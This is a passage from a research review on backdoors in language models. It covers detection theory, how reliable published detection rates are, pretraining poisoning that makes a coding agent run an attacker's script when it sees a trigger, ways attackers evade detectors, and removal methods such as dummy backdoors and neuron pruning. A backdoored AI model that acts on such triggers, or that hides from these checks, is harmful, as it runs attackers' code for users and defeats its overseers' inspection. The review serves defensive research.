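In a decision tree, for example, a defender can detect a backdoor by counting the questions the tree asks about an input. A tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches an answer at a leaf. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf 30 questions deep receives only one input in 2³⁰. For a tree with 1,000 leaves, the chance that a random input gets that deep is at most about one in a million. Suppose the backdoored tree f* differs from the original tree f on at most one input in 2⁶⁰. The trigger must then reach a leaf at least 30 questions deep in one of the two trees. If both leaves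 were shallower, they would share more than one input in 2⁶⁰, and the trees would disagree on all of those inputs. The trigger almost certainly isn't that deep in f, because it was picked at random after the attacker chose f, so it is almost certainly that deep in f*. The defender can therefore flag any input that reaches a leaf 30 or more questions deep, without learning anything or testing another input.

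Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence against backdoors works for the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits, assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Such an obfuscator rewrites circuits so that, if two circuits of similar size behave identically, nobody can efficiently tell which one a rewritten version came from.

In the proof, f is an obfuscated pseudorandom function, which uses a secret key to give each input an answer that looks like a coin toss. To make f*, the attacker replaces the key with one that works everywhere except at the trigger, and hard-codes the wrong answer there. Obfuscation hides that the circuit treats one input specially, and the altered key gives no usable information about the right answer. Even with the whole circuit and the trigger, the defender can't efficiently tell whether the circuit's answer at the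 trigger is correct.

A defender with unlimited time would win this game almost every time. The two circuits disagree on one input out of 2ⁿ, while the VC dimension of the class grows only polynomially with n. The evidence of a backdoor therefore exists, but finding it takes too much computation.

Kalavasis and colleagues used obfuscation in 2024 to hide backdoors in neural networks and language models from defenders with full access to the weights. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* points out that such constructions are far from practical and that even the models without backdoors must contain obfuscated circuits. A defender who found such a circuit in an ordinary language model would have good reason to be suspicious.

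A backdoor can evade simple internal checks without any cryptography. Thomas Read found an example among logical formulas, in which each gate combines two values with AND or OR. Compare

f = x₂ AND x₃,

f* = (x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃)) AND x₂.

The two formulas disagree only when x₁ and x₂ are 1 and x₃ is 0. Read's example extends this pattern to any number of variables, and the formulas still disagree on only one input. With 21 variables, a straightforward version of the backdoored formula has a part that becomes 1 on only about one input in a million, which a detector could easily notice. In Read's version, every gate receives each possible combination of values on at least one-eighth of inputs, so a detector that checked the gates one at a time would find nothing unusual, even on the trigger. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defence might first rewrite the formula into a form that exposes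 the rare part.

They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their obfuscated circuits, but find it much more plausible that a trained model could be hard to interpret in a looser sense. A defender with the original key could easily detect the trigger in their obfuscated circuit, and they suggest that access to the training process and data might similarly reveal a trigger hidden in a trained model.

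## How far can published detection rates be trusted?

The theorems don't rule out detectors that catch the backdoors people actually plant, and many papers report catching more than 90% of them. But when a buyer's detector flags a model, the chance that the model really has a backdoor also depends on the false positive rate and on how common backdoors are.

### Rare backdoors and false alarms

Suppose a hub hosts 10,000 models and 10 of them have a backdoor. A detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. It flags nine of the 10 backdoored models and about 100 of the 9,990 clean ones, so only about 8% of the flagged models have a backdoor.

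In general, if a share π of models have backdoors, and the detector flags a share s of those and a share f of clean models, the share of alarms that are real is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

The table applies this to the same detector and the same 10,000 models.

| Models with a backdoor | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 50 | 99% |
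| 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 8% |

Benchmarks often contain a high share of backdoored models. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* used 140 models from TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors, and half of them were backdoored. Nobody knows the share on public hubs, but it is presumably far lower.

The detector is still useful when backdoors are rare. In the last row, about one in 9,900 of the models that the detector clears has a backdoor, compared with one in 1,000 before the scan. The defender could also run a second detector on the 109 flagged models. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first detector's, it would flag about eight backdoored models and one clean one.

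It is hard to find detectors whose errors are independent, though. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report on TrojAI, describes "natural trojans", which are shortcuts that clean models learn from their training data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can sometimes exploit these shortcuts like a planted trigger, and they often caused false alarms. Two detectors that both respond to such a shortcut would flag the same clean model.

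A false positive rate of 1% is also hard to establish. If a detector flags none of n clean models, its true rate could be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. Supporting a claim of 1% therefore takes about 300 clean models, and 0.1% takes about 3,000. Microsoft's scanner, tested on only 13 clean models, could still raise about 2,000 false alarms on the imaginary hub.

### A benchmark of 800 backdoored models

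Hughes, Xing and colleagues built a much larger set of test models for their benchmark, *ToxScreen*. It contains roughly 800 backdoored models, fine-tuned from six base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Some backdoors stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and others make it label harmful prompts as safe, adopt a negative tone or criticise a particular person. The triggers range from the single token "pls" to Gen-Z slang. For each configuration, the team also fine-tuned a model without the poisoned examples to distinguish the effects of the backdoor from those of fine-tuning.

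The defender in this benchmark has to recover the trigger. They have the model's weights and know which misbehaviour to look for, but have no training data or clean reference model.

Some backdoors worked too rarely to be a fair test of a detector. The best one for negative tone succeeded on 83% of triggered prompts in the 1-billion-parameter model, but on only 5% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 8% in the largest. Missing it in the 7-billion-parameter model would therefore be a minor failure for a detector.

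The simplest method attaches about 24,000 tokens, one at a time, to about 150 prompts and ranks the tokens by how often they produce the misbehaviour. The researchers put the planted trigger in the pool, so the test measures whether the trigger stands out, not whether a defender would think of trying it. This makes little difference for a single-token trigger, because a defender could try the whole vocabulary. But a defender could hardly try every two-token phrase, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion of them.

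The trigger ranked first in half of the test cases. In many of the others, too many unplanted tokens also worked for the trigger to stand out. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model backdoored to stop refusing, the median unplanted token made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests. In a Qwen model backdoored to mislabel harmful prompts, 97% of random tokens had the same effect as the trigger, so the trigger's first-place rank there was meaningless. In another Qwen model, the trigger ranked 345th.

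Searching with gradients did worse. Hughes and colleagues tried GCG, a standard method that changes a short string token by token to make the model more likely to comply, and a version of it that rewards moving the model's activations away from the direction associated with refusal. Both methods recovered 0% of the planted triggers and instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that defeat safety training without any backdoor.

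A third method, based on curvature, recovered 42%. It starts with B, which measures how strongly the activations point in the refusal direction, and calculates how the input x and the weights θ interact to produce it:

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x.

The method summarises M by its largest singular value, σ₁, and gives a candidate string c the score

ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c).

Suppose refusal, B, depends on one weight θ and one input x, with B = θx. The second derivative with respect to θ and x is then 1. A jailbreak might subtract a constant, giving B = θx − 5. The model no longer refuses, but the second derivative and the score are both still 1. A backdoor might instead bypass most of the mechanism, leaving B = 0.2θx, which lowers both to 0.2. The researchers expected real triggers to differ from jailbreaks in roughly this way.

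In the full paper, the same score is used to filter the results of the token search. Keeping only tokens that worked at least 30% of the time and scored at most 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. But the cutoff is 0.70 in the paper's description of the method. The plot also averages the planted triggers over several kinds of attack, which could hide individual failures. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, the workshop version, concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably finds the backdoor.

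The backdoors also affected accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Scores ranged from about 7.5 points below that of the matching clean model to 10 points above it. Backdoors that disabled refusals lowered the score, while those that changed the model's tone or its treatment of a person raised it. Scores on three other standard tests changed little. *ToxScreen* suggests monitoring TruthfulQA for signs of tampering, but the change is visible only in comparison with a clean model fine-tuned on the same data, which the defender in this benchmark doesn't have.

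The team also trained some backdoors with a penalty for changing the model's activations on clean inputs. This cut the average success rate of refusal backdoors from about 39% to 9%. Backdoors that trigger a negative tone still had an average success rate of about 68%, excluding an 8-billion-parameter model whose general abilities collapsed. The paper doesn't report whether these backdoors were harder to detect, so the penalty may have made them less reliable without helping the attacker.

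### Does the defender need to know the payload?

Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants the model to do. Models have many harmless conditional behaviours, such as answering in Spanish when a prompt starts with "Respond Spanish:", and these phrases work much as a trigger activates a backdoor. A detector that searched for any phrase with a large effect would find a huge number of these harmless phrases. They add that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears.

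Khilar's method is a counterexample to both points. It uses only the weights and requires no knowledge of the trigger or payload, yet its top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, so these backdoors left traces that could be found without the trigger. Harmless behaviour such as answering in Spanish is not a problem, because the base model and the clean fine-tuned models used for comparison also behave that way.

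A clean reference can thus replace knowledge of the payload. Activation-matched finetuning uses a clean anchor this way. *BackFlush* (2026) also needs a clean model, although the title describes its detection as "knowledge-free". It trains both the suspect and the clean model to respond to a new trigger, and flags the suspect if its loss starts much lower than the clean model's, on the theory that a model with one backdoor learns another more easily. The scanner built by Bullwinkel and colleagues uses no reference but, as explained earlier, needs some knowledge of the payload.

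Hughes and colleagues' claim is therefore plausible for a defender without a reference model, the case they describe, but too strong as a general rule. Even a defender who has a reference model can't tell from the comparison alone whether a difference is malicious. A company might have trained its model to respond to a harmless passphrase, and someone would have to investigate what the phrase does.

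Khilar's perfect score also depended on the attacker not knowing the method. When Khilar added the detector's score as a penalty during training, the method recovered no triggers at any penalty strength, while the attack success rate stayed at 1.00 and clean accuracy didn't change. Another attacker kept the backdoor out of the layers that the method reads and made those layers look normally fine-tuned. The method recovered none of the 16 triggers, and the attack success rate was still 1.00 in eight of the models.

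In all eight penalised models, the trigger still ranked first at one or more of the places Khilar's method examined, but another token scored higher somewhere else. The method picks the token with the highest score overall, so it returned the wrong one. A better way of combining the scores might recover the trigger, though an attacker could then train against that too.

### Training a backdoor too little or too much

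An attacker may be able to evade a detector without knowing which one the defender uses. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* showed in 2024 that changing how intensely a model trains on the poisoned data can be enough. The experiments used RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to classify film reviews and hate speech.

Two of the three detectors tried to reconstruct the trigger. They searched for a string t that minimises

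L(t) = average of −ln P(attacker's label | x + t)

over clean inputs x. If adding t gives the attacker's label a probability of 0.5 on every input, L is 0.69. If it gives 0.99, L is 0.01. A string with a very low L is a sign of a backdoor. The third detector classified models by statistics of their weights, such as each layer's average and spread.

The researchers compared a standard backdoor with one trained more lightly and one trained much more heavily, using two datasets, three kinds of trigger and three detectors. The lightly and heavily trained backdoors were each harder to detect than the standard one in 12 of the 18 combinations. On hate speech, the weight-based detector's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%.

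Light and heavy training cause different problems for a detector. In one case, L at the true trigger was about 0.6 in the standard model and about 5.0 in the lightly trained one. The search could still find the trigger, but the detector would probably dismiss it. In the heavily trained model, the trigger worked well but similar strings did not, so the search had nothing to guide it to the trigger. The same change could defeat other methods that rely on similar strings also working, such as Microsoft's scanner. Heavy training also moved the weights outside the range that the weight-based detector was trained to recognise.

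The scores count only backdoored models, so they don't show whether the detectors also raised more false alarms. One detector that reconstructs triggers caught 81% of TrojAI's backdoored sentiment models but almost none of the standard backdoors in the film-review models. Evidently, factors other than training intensity can also lower detection rates.

TrojAI later found a similar weakness with larger language models. In a 2024 round, organisers accepted only backdoors that worked on more than 95% of triggered inputs, and four teams' detectors achieved a perfect AUROC of 1.0. When the organisers tested those detectors on 12 models whose backdoors worked less often, AUROC fell by varying amounts, in the worst case to about chance. But in an earlier round on question answering, the median fall was less than 0.05.

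The effect therefore depends on the detector, as it did when Keenan and colleagues tested the same simple backdoor early and late in training. A benchmark that accepts only highly reliable backdoors can hide these differences.

### Backdoors from pretraining

Hughes and colleagues also criticise their own test models. Researchers usually make such models by fine-tuning them with little compute, which often has side effects that would discourage anyone from using them. A real attacker might instead put poisoned text on the public web and wait for a developer to collect it for pretraining.

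Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this from start to finish. The team, which included researchers from UC Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic, trained three Qwen3 models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then trained each model on only clean data to become an agent that writes terminal commands. The payload was a command that would download and run an attacker's script. They tested two triggers, a rare string of characters and any file path containing "anthropic", the second of which could easily occur in a user's own request.

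The researchers collected 32 answers to each prompt. For their headline figure, they counted a prompt as a success if any of the 32 contained the attacker's command. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Model size | Trigger | Prompts with a success in 32 answers | Range over three runs | Share of single answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | File path | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% |
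| 1.7 billion | File path | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | File path | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 10.5% | 3.8–20.0% | 1.8% |

An attacker with one chance can expect the 4-billion-parameter model to produce the command about half the time, not 92.7% of the time. Successes with the rare string must also have been concentrated in a small share of prompts. If every prompt with the string had a 1.8% chance of success per answer, about 44% of prompts would succeed at least once in 32 answers, but only 10.5% did.

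Variation between runs matters just as much when designing a test. The 1.7-billion-parameter models had the same design and the same amount of poisoned data, yet the attack's success rate ranged from 24% to 84%. A team that trained only one model could have concluded that the attack was either weak or strong.

After the clean training, none of the poisoned models produced the command on 300 ordinary requests for terminal commands, which the paper reports as a 0.0% false activation rate. When the researchers removed the rare trigger string from the test prompts, at most 0.06% of single answers contained the command. Counted by prompt, as in the headline figure, the rate was up to 1.0%, compared with 10.5% for the largest model with the trigger.

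The published controls are weaker for the more successful trigger because they don't include the obvious comparison, the same requests with another company's name in the file path. The 0.0% shows that the backdoor doesn't activate on ordinary requests, but not how specific it is to "anthropic".

The poisoned models were about as capable as the clean ones. At 4 billion parameters, they averaged 58.5% on five standard tests after pretraining, against 58.3% for the clean model. This doesn't show that pretraining hides a backdoor better than fine-tuning does, because scores on three of the five tests (ARC, HellaSwag and Winogrande) had also changed little in the fine-tuned *ToxScreen* models. The score that did change was on TruthfulQA, which Hu and colleagues didn't use. They also didn't check whether their models had become easier to jailbreak.

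Hu and colleagues also did not run any backdoor detectors. The detection rates in earlier sections mostly come from fine-tuned models, and some of those detection methods rely on evidence that would be missing here. Comparing the model with its base would reveal little, as with Gaperon, and the file-path trigger puts no strange text in the prompt. The payload still has to appear as a command, so Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run.

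The amount of poison matters too. Poisoning 0.1% of the training text would take roughly 500,000 documents. With 2,500 poisoned documents, a 4-billion-parameter model produced the command at least once in 32 answers on only 1.4% of prompts containing the rare string. None of five models trained with 250 poisoned documents produced it. Souly and colleagues had found that 250 documents were enough for a simpler backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters, so a test of one kind of payload is weak evidence of how much poison another would need. Success increased with model size in Hu and colleagues' experiments, but their largest model is far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

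### What a fair test should report

A fair test uses models that the detector's designers haven't seen. TrojAI kept its test models secret and had teams submit their detectors as sealed software. In one of the early image rounds, a team's first good results on the public training models did not carry over to the secret ones. Several detectors that did well in their own round also did badly on models from other rounds. As an easier safeguard, Khilar wrote down the complete detection rule before creating the triggers for the final test. This at least prevents a researcher from choosing the cutoff that gives the best result.

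Clean models need as much care in an evaluation as backdoored ones. Khilar found that an earlier version of the score wrongly flagged two of six clean models because their training differed from that of the reference models. A correction reduced this to none of six, but with so few models the true false positive rate could still be almost 40%. A useful report would give the number of clean models, how they were trained, the uncertainty in the false positive rate, and the threshold as well as the AUROC.

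Harmless odd strings are a good control for detectors that look for triggered inputs. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, an informal account of a search for unknown triggers, describes a linear probe whose AUROC was about the same for such strings as for real triggers. Comparing the real triggers only with ordinary prompts would have made the probe look successful, even though it may have been detecting only unusual text.

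For each backdoor, readers also need the attack success rate on a single attempt, the false activation rate on inputs that nearly match the trigger, and the variation between training runs. Repeated runs of one design are not independent evidence about other designs, so a report should count runs and designs separately. TrojAI's detectors handled changes in model architecture fairly well but were extremely sensitive to learning rate and training length, which suggests that evaluations should deliberately vary both rather than use one standard setting.

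Finally, the test should include an attacker who knows the detector and tries to hide the backdoor from it, and should report how well the backdoor works afterward. If hiding the backdoor lowers its success rate to 13%, the detector has made the attack much less effective even though it misses the backdoor. Khilar's detector missed a backdoor with a 100% success rate, so the attacker lost no effectiveness by evading it.

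## Can a backdoor be removed without being found?

A defender who treats every downloaded model for backdoors doesn't have to work out which models have one, so false alarms stop being a problem. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to hand washing, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none. But the treatment has to be harmless to clean models. On the imaginary hub with 10 backdoored models out of 10,000, a treatment that made models noticeably worse would damage 9,990 clean models to repair 10.

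Retraining from scratch on trusted data would remove the backdoor, but few defenders can afford it. Fine-tuning on clean examples is much cheaper but often fails. Clean examples don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change the model's response to it. CROW, the defence that smooths out jumps between layers, perturbs the clean examples to address this. Other methods plant a second backdoor, weaken selected neurons or alter the activations while the model runs.

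### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, started by checking whether backdoors with the same purpose work in similar ways. They trained models with pairs of backdoors that both switch off refusals, and measured the average change that each trigger t causes in the activations h at layer l:

TACₗ(t) = average over x of [hₗ(x with t) − hₗ(x)].

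In the middle and later layers, the activation changes caused by two triggers of the same type, such as two literary styles, had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. For triggers of different types, it was often 0.6 to 0.8. This similarity is probably not due only to the model giving similar answers, because a jailbreak string that drew nearly the same answers caused less similar activation changes, although that comparison used only 16 prompts.

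The defence uses this overlap. The defender first trains the suspect model to comply with harmful requests that contain a known trigger, "BadMagic", and then trains it to refuse those requests. If the attacker's backdoor relies on the same internal changes, the second step should weaken it too.

Iwahana and colleagues tested this on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The attacker's trigger was a random string, a Shakespearean style or a sentence structure. In models that already had a backdoor, the treatment cut the attack success rate from 55–93% to 0–7%. Planting the dummy backdoor did not weaken the attacker's backdoor, so the improvement came from the second step.

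The table compares several treatments of the Llama model. The first three columns of figures give the attack success rate for each trigger. The last column gives the score out of ten that the version with the random-string backdoor got on MT-Bench, a test of written answers.

| Treatment | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% | 5.30 |
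| Fine-tuning on refusals | 58% | 88% | 24% | 5.40 |
| CROW | 76% | 91% | 77% | 5.16 |
| BEEAR | 8% | 59% | 16% | 1.59 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1% | 7% | 2% | 5.44 |

BEEAR searches for a change in the activations that makes the model comply with harmful requests, then trains the model to refuse even when that change is present. It nearly removed the random-string backdoor but ruined the model's ordinary answers. CROW cut the success rate of most backdoors to below 5% in its own developers' tests, but it barely affected these backdoors. A removal rate measured on one set of backdoors may therefore not hold for another.

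The dummy backdoor left MT-Bench scores roughly unchanged for Llama and Qwen, but Mistral's fell from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2.

The defender must know what the attacker's backdoor does, though not what triggers it. Iwahana and colleagues also tried a dummy backdoor that makes the model open its replies with "You are stupid". Removing it worked well against other backdoors with the same payload, but barely weakened one that switches off refusals. They suggest planting several dummy backdoors with different payloads, which would require more resources and might harm ordinary performance.

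### Gathering backdoors together

*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method, Locphylax, which they say requires no knowledge of the attacker's trigger or payload. The defender plants two backdoors that both make the model reply "What can I say". A penalty during training pulls the last-layer activations for the two triggers together. Activations for the attacker's trigger then tend to fall in the same region, and the planted reply replaces the attacker's payload. Finally, the defender trains the model to answer correctly when the planted triggers are present.

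An experiment on one Qwen model supports the idea that the backdoors come to share components. Working in the layers that mattered most to the backdoor, Lin and colleagues made one attention head at a time spread its attention evenly over the text. This cut the original backdoor's success by about 40% on average before the new backdoors were added, and by about 94% afterwards. The most important layer also moved from layer 18 to layer 4.

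The main tests used models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. The triggers were the word "cf", the phrase "Current year 2024" and a passage of Shakespeare. The table gives averages over the three triggers.

| Model | Attack success before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After Locphylax | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after Locphylax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95.6% | 41.5% | 5.9% | 93.5% | 94.6% |
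| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.3% | 2.9% | 95.1% | 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.3% | 89.6% | 4.4% | 94.3% | 94.4% |

The paper's headline figure, an average attack success rate of 4.41%, matches the mean of the three Locphylax averages, so it describes one classification task, where individual results ranged from 0% to 9.2%. The best competing method for each model left an average attack success rate between 9% and 19%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, hardly changed, averaging 63.4% before treatment and 63.7% after.

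Lin and colleagues also tested backdoors planted by editing weights and by corrupting reinforcement learning from human feedback. After treatment, these backdoors worked between 0% and 8.25% of the time.

These results seem to conflict with Iwahana and colleagues' finding that the dummy backdoor must share the attacker's aim, but differences between the experiments may explain why. In the film-review tests, the planted and unknown backdoors had different payloads but affected the same task, and the final training taught the model the correct answers to that task. In Iwahana and colleagues' failed test, one backdoor made the model insult users and the other made it answer harmful requests. Locphylax may work when the defender doesn't know the payload, but the film-review results don't show that it works when the defender doesn't know the task either.

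### Weakening a few neurons

A defender can also look for the neurons that a backdoor uses. The DeCNIP method, from *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, searches for short strings that make a harmful request look more like a harmless one inside the model, as the triggers described earlier do. It then compares each neuron's average activity with and without these strings. It treats neurons whose activity rises sharply or changes sign as critical, and multiplies their weights by a factor below 1 to weaken them, or by 0 to switch them off.

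The tests covered six models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, all with backdoors that switch off refusals. DeCNIP reduced the attack success rate by more than 95% in relative terms. It altered 0.1% of neurons and preserved an average of 97% of ordinary performance. In the paper's preliminary experiments, "BadMagic" worked on 70% of harmful requests in a Llama-2 model, a rate that a 95% relative reduction would bring down to 3.5%.

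The search doesn't have to find the exact trigger. In the same Llama-2 model, the fragment "BadMag" worked 66% of the time and "agic" worked 52%. But similar searches in the *ToxScreen* benchmark recovered none of the planted triggers and found jailbreaks instead. DeCNIP may therefore be weakening neurons that jailbreaks and backdoors both use. This would still make the model safer, but it would do nothing about a backdoor that doesn't affect refusals, such as one that slants the model's opinion of a company.

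### Pushing the activations back

Steering leaves the weights as they are and changes the activations as the model runs. At a chosen layer, the defender replaces the activations h with

h′ = h − αv,

where v is a direction and α sets the size of the push. If v is the direction in which the trigger moves the activations, a push of the right size cancels the trigger's effect.

In November 2026, Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters by pushing the models' activations in a chosen direction. They built one direction from the six questions in Anthropic's work on sleeper-agent probes. These questions can be written without knowing the trigger, but the direction worked no better than random ones. No single push switched off the backdoor in every model of a family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better,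 but a user who downloads a suspect model wouldn't know the trigger.

Pushing activations along a poorly chosen direction fails partly because little of the push counters the trigger's effect. Suppose the trigger moves the activations by 5 units. A random direction has the cosine of 0.016 mentioned earlier, so cancelling that movement would take a push of 5/0.016, or about 310 units, and nearly all of it would disturb something else. A less accurate direction can be enough for detection, which only requires that triggered and clean inputs get different scores. The Gaperon experiments also showed that a feature that identifies a backdoor may not control it.

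Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers. Tests of other treatments may have the same problem. Lin and colleagues used film-review labeling and MMLU to measure how much Locphylax harmed performance, and neither requires the model to write much. The loss in the Mistral models treated with a dummy backdoor showed up on MT-Bench, which requires longer written answers.

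### Does a low success rate mean the backdoor is gone?

The researchers in these studies had planted the backdoor themselves, so they knew the trigger and could test whether it still worked after treatment. A real defender usually can't run this test because they don't know the trigger, and none of the search techniques in *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* was reliable.

A defender using a dummy backdoor can measure only whether the dummy is gone. In Iwahana and colleagues' test with mismatched payloads, removing the dummy left the attacker's backdoor almost intact, so a defender who checked only the dummy trigger would have thought the treatment had worked. The defender could learn more by testing a few other triggers of their own, but only about similar backdoors.

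Even with the right trigger, a low success rate can be misleading if it counts only one exact payload. Suppose a backdoor makes the model answer every triggered request with "Sorry, I can't do that." After treatment, 5 out of 100 triggered requests get this sentence, 60 get a refusal in different words and 35 get a proper answer. Counting only the original sentence gives a success rate of 5%, even though the trigger still prevents a proper answer to 65 requests. This mistake is easy to make when a defense overwrites the payload, as Locphylax does in its first stage, so testers should also check that triggered inputs get good answers.

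Iwahana and colleagues used a broader measure, counting any reply without a recognised refusal phrase as a success. This can attribute to the backdoor failures that have another cause. In their models with backdoors triggered by a random string or a sentence structure, harmful requests rewritten in a Biblical style avoided refusal 72% to 86% of the time, before anyone had planted a Biblical trigger. The style itself may have made the requests harder for the models to interpret or weakened their refusals. The same effect could explain some of the success attributed to the Shakespearean backdoor, and some of the improvement after treatment could come from better handling of odd prose.

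With few test prompts, a measured success rate of zero doesn't rule out a backdoor that still works occasionally. Iwahana and colleagues used 99 harmful requests for each test, so even if none succeeded, the true rate could be up to about 3%. Lin and colleagues used only 26 examples to test a backdoor that makes the model refuse first and then comply. Locphylax reduced the backdoor's measured success rate to zero, but the true rate could be as high as 11%.

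A treatment might also block a backdoor without erasing it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports a similar problem with unlearning, which trains a model to forget hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A treated backdoor could likewise remain in the weights, and later fine-tuning might restore it. A researcher could check for this by fine-tuning the treated model on unrelated data and trying the trigger again.

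### Attackers who expect the treatment

Iwahana and colleagues did not test their defence against an attacker who knows about it. They argue that such an attacker would find it difficult to adapt, because the defender chooses and plants the dummy backdoor after receiving the model. But they acknowledge that the attacker could try to build a backdoor whose trigger changes the activations in an unusual way, so that it shares little with the dummy. The attacker wouldn't need to know the defender's trigger for this. Practising on several dummy backdoors with the same payload might be enough.

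Lin and colleagues call their refuse-then-comply backdoor "adaptive", but it only delays the payload. Locphylax relies on a backdoor's activations being close to those of the planted backdoors, and this backdoor doesn't try to keep them apart. Ordinary methods also did well against it, and two reached zero on the Qwen model. DeCNIP's threat model likewise leaves out an attacker who trains the backdoor to avoid the neurons DeCNIP would weaken. It covers only an attacker who makes sure the backdoor works and the model stays useful.

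It is therefore unclear how much reliability an attacker would lose by evading any of these treatments. Hiding from detectors did not reduce one backdoor's success but eliminated most of another's, so the loss probably depends on the treatment.

### Removal with a proof

Goldwasser and colleagues' 2024 theorems cover every attacker, including one who knows the defence and has planted a cryptographically undetectable backdoor, which a 2022 proof showed can exist. However, the theorems apply only to certain kinds of problem that a model might be solving.

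They build on an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u and calculates

P(P(x, +, u), +, P(y, −, u)).

The two u's cancel, so the result is x + y if all three calls are correct, which happens about 0.85³ ≈ 61% of the time. After 101 repetitions with fresh random numbers, the most common answer is correct about 99% of the time, even though the user never learns which inputs are faulty.

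A similar method works for a model whose correct outputs lie close to a linear function. An attacker may have corrupted the output at a particular input x\*, so the defender instead queries two other inputs on a straight line through x\* and extrapolates linearly from their outputs to x\*. The defender repeats this with new pairs and takes the median of the results. Each input in a pair, taken alone, is uniformly random, and the attacker can't have corrupted the outputs for many such inputs without making the model visibly inaccurate. Querying inputs close to x\* would be less safe, since the attacker could have corrupted the outputs for all of them.

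The method makes small errors larger. If the two inputs are 0.9 and 1.0 units from x\*, the estimate is

10 f(0.9) − 9 f(1.0),

where f(r) is the model's answer at distance r. Errors of 0.01 in the two answers can add up to 0.19. This gets worse as the number of dimensions n grows, because random points crowd towards the edge of the space. In a 100-dimensional ball, half the volume lies in the outermost 0.7% of the radius, so two random points are often at nearly the same distance from the centre. The error grows roughly in proportion to n. In return, the defender needs no labelled examples, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes a number proportional to n. An attacker can still influence the answer within the error margin.

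Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a version for polynomials, in which errors can grow far more, and one that produces an entire clean model. The latter applies to inputs made of n values, each +1 or −1. Any function of such inputs is a sum of products of the values, each with a coefficient. For example, a rule that answers −1 only when both of its inputs are −1 is

½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ½x₁x₂.

The theorem requires every nonzero coefficient to be reasonably large and the correct labels to lie close to such a function. An attacker who changes the model's answers on 1% of inputs can move a coefficient by at most 0.02, which isn't enough to hide a coefficient of 0.5. The defender can therefore use the suspect model to find which products have nonzero coefficients, then estimate those coefficients from trusted data. The new model built from these estimates has almost the same probability distribution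 whether or not the suspect model had a backdoor. For decision trees of depth at most log₂ n, this takes polynomial time, while the standard method of learning such functions from random examples takes about n^(log n) time.

The defender can check that the suspect model is accurate on average by testing it on a modest number of trusted examples, but generally has to assume that the correct answers have the required form. Goldwasser and colleagues show that every secure method needs some assumption about the data. Their methods also assume that inputs are spread evenly over a known space. Prompts are not spread this way, and nobody has shown that good answers to them follow a linear rule, a low-degree polynomial or a short list of large coefficients. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques could one day work on real models.
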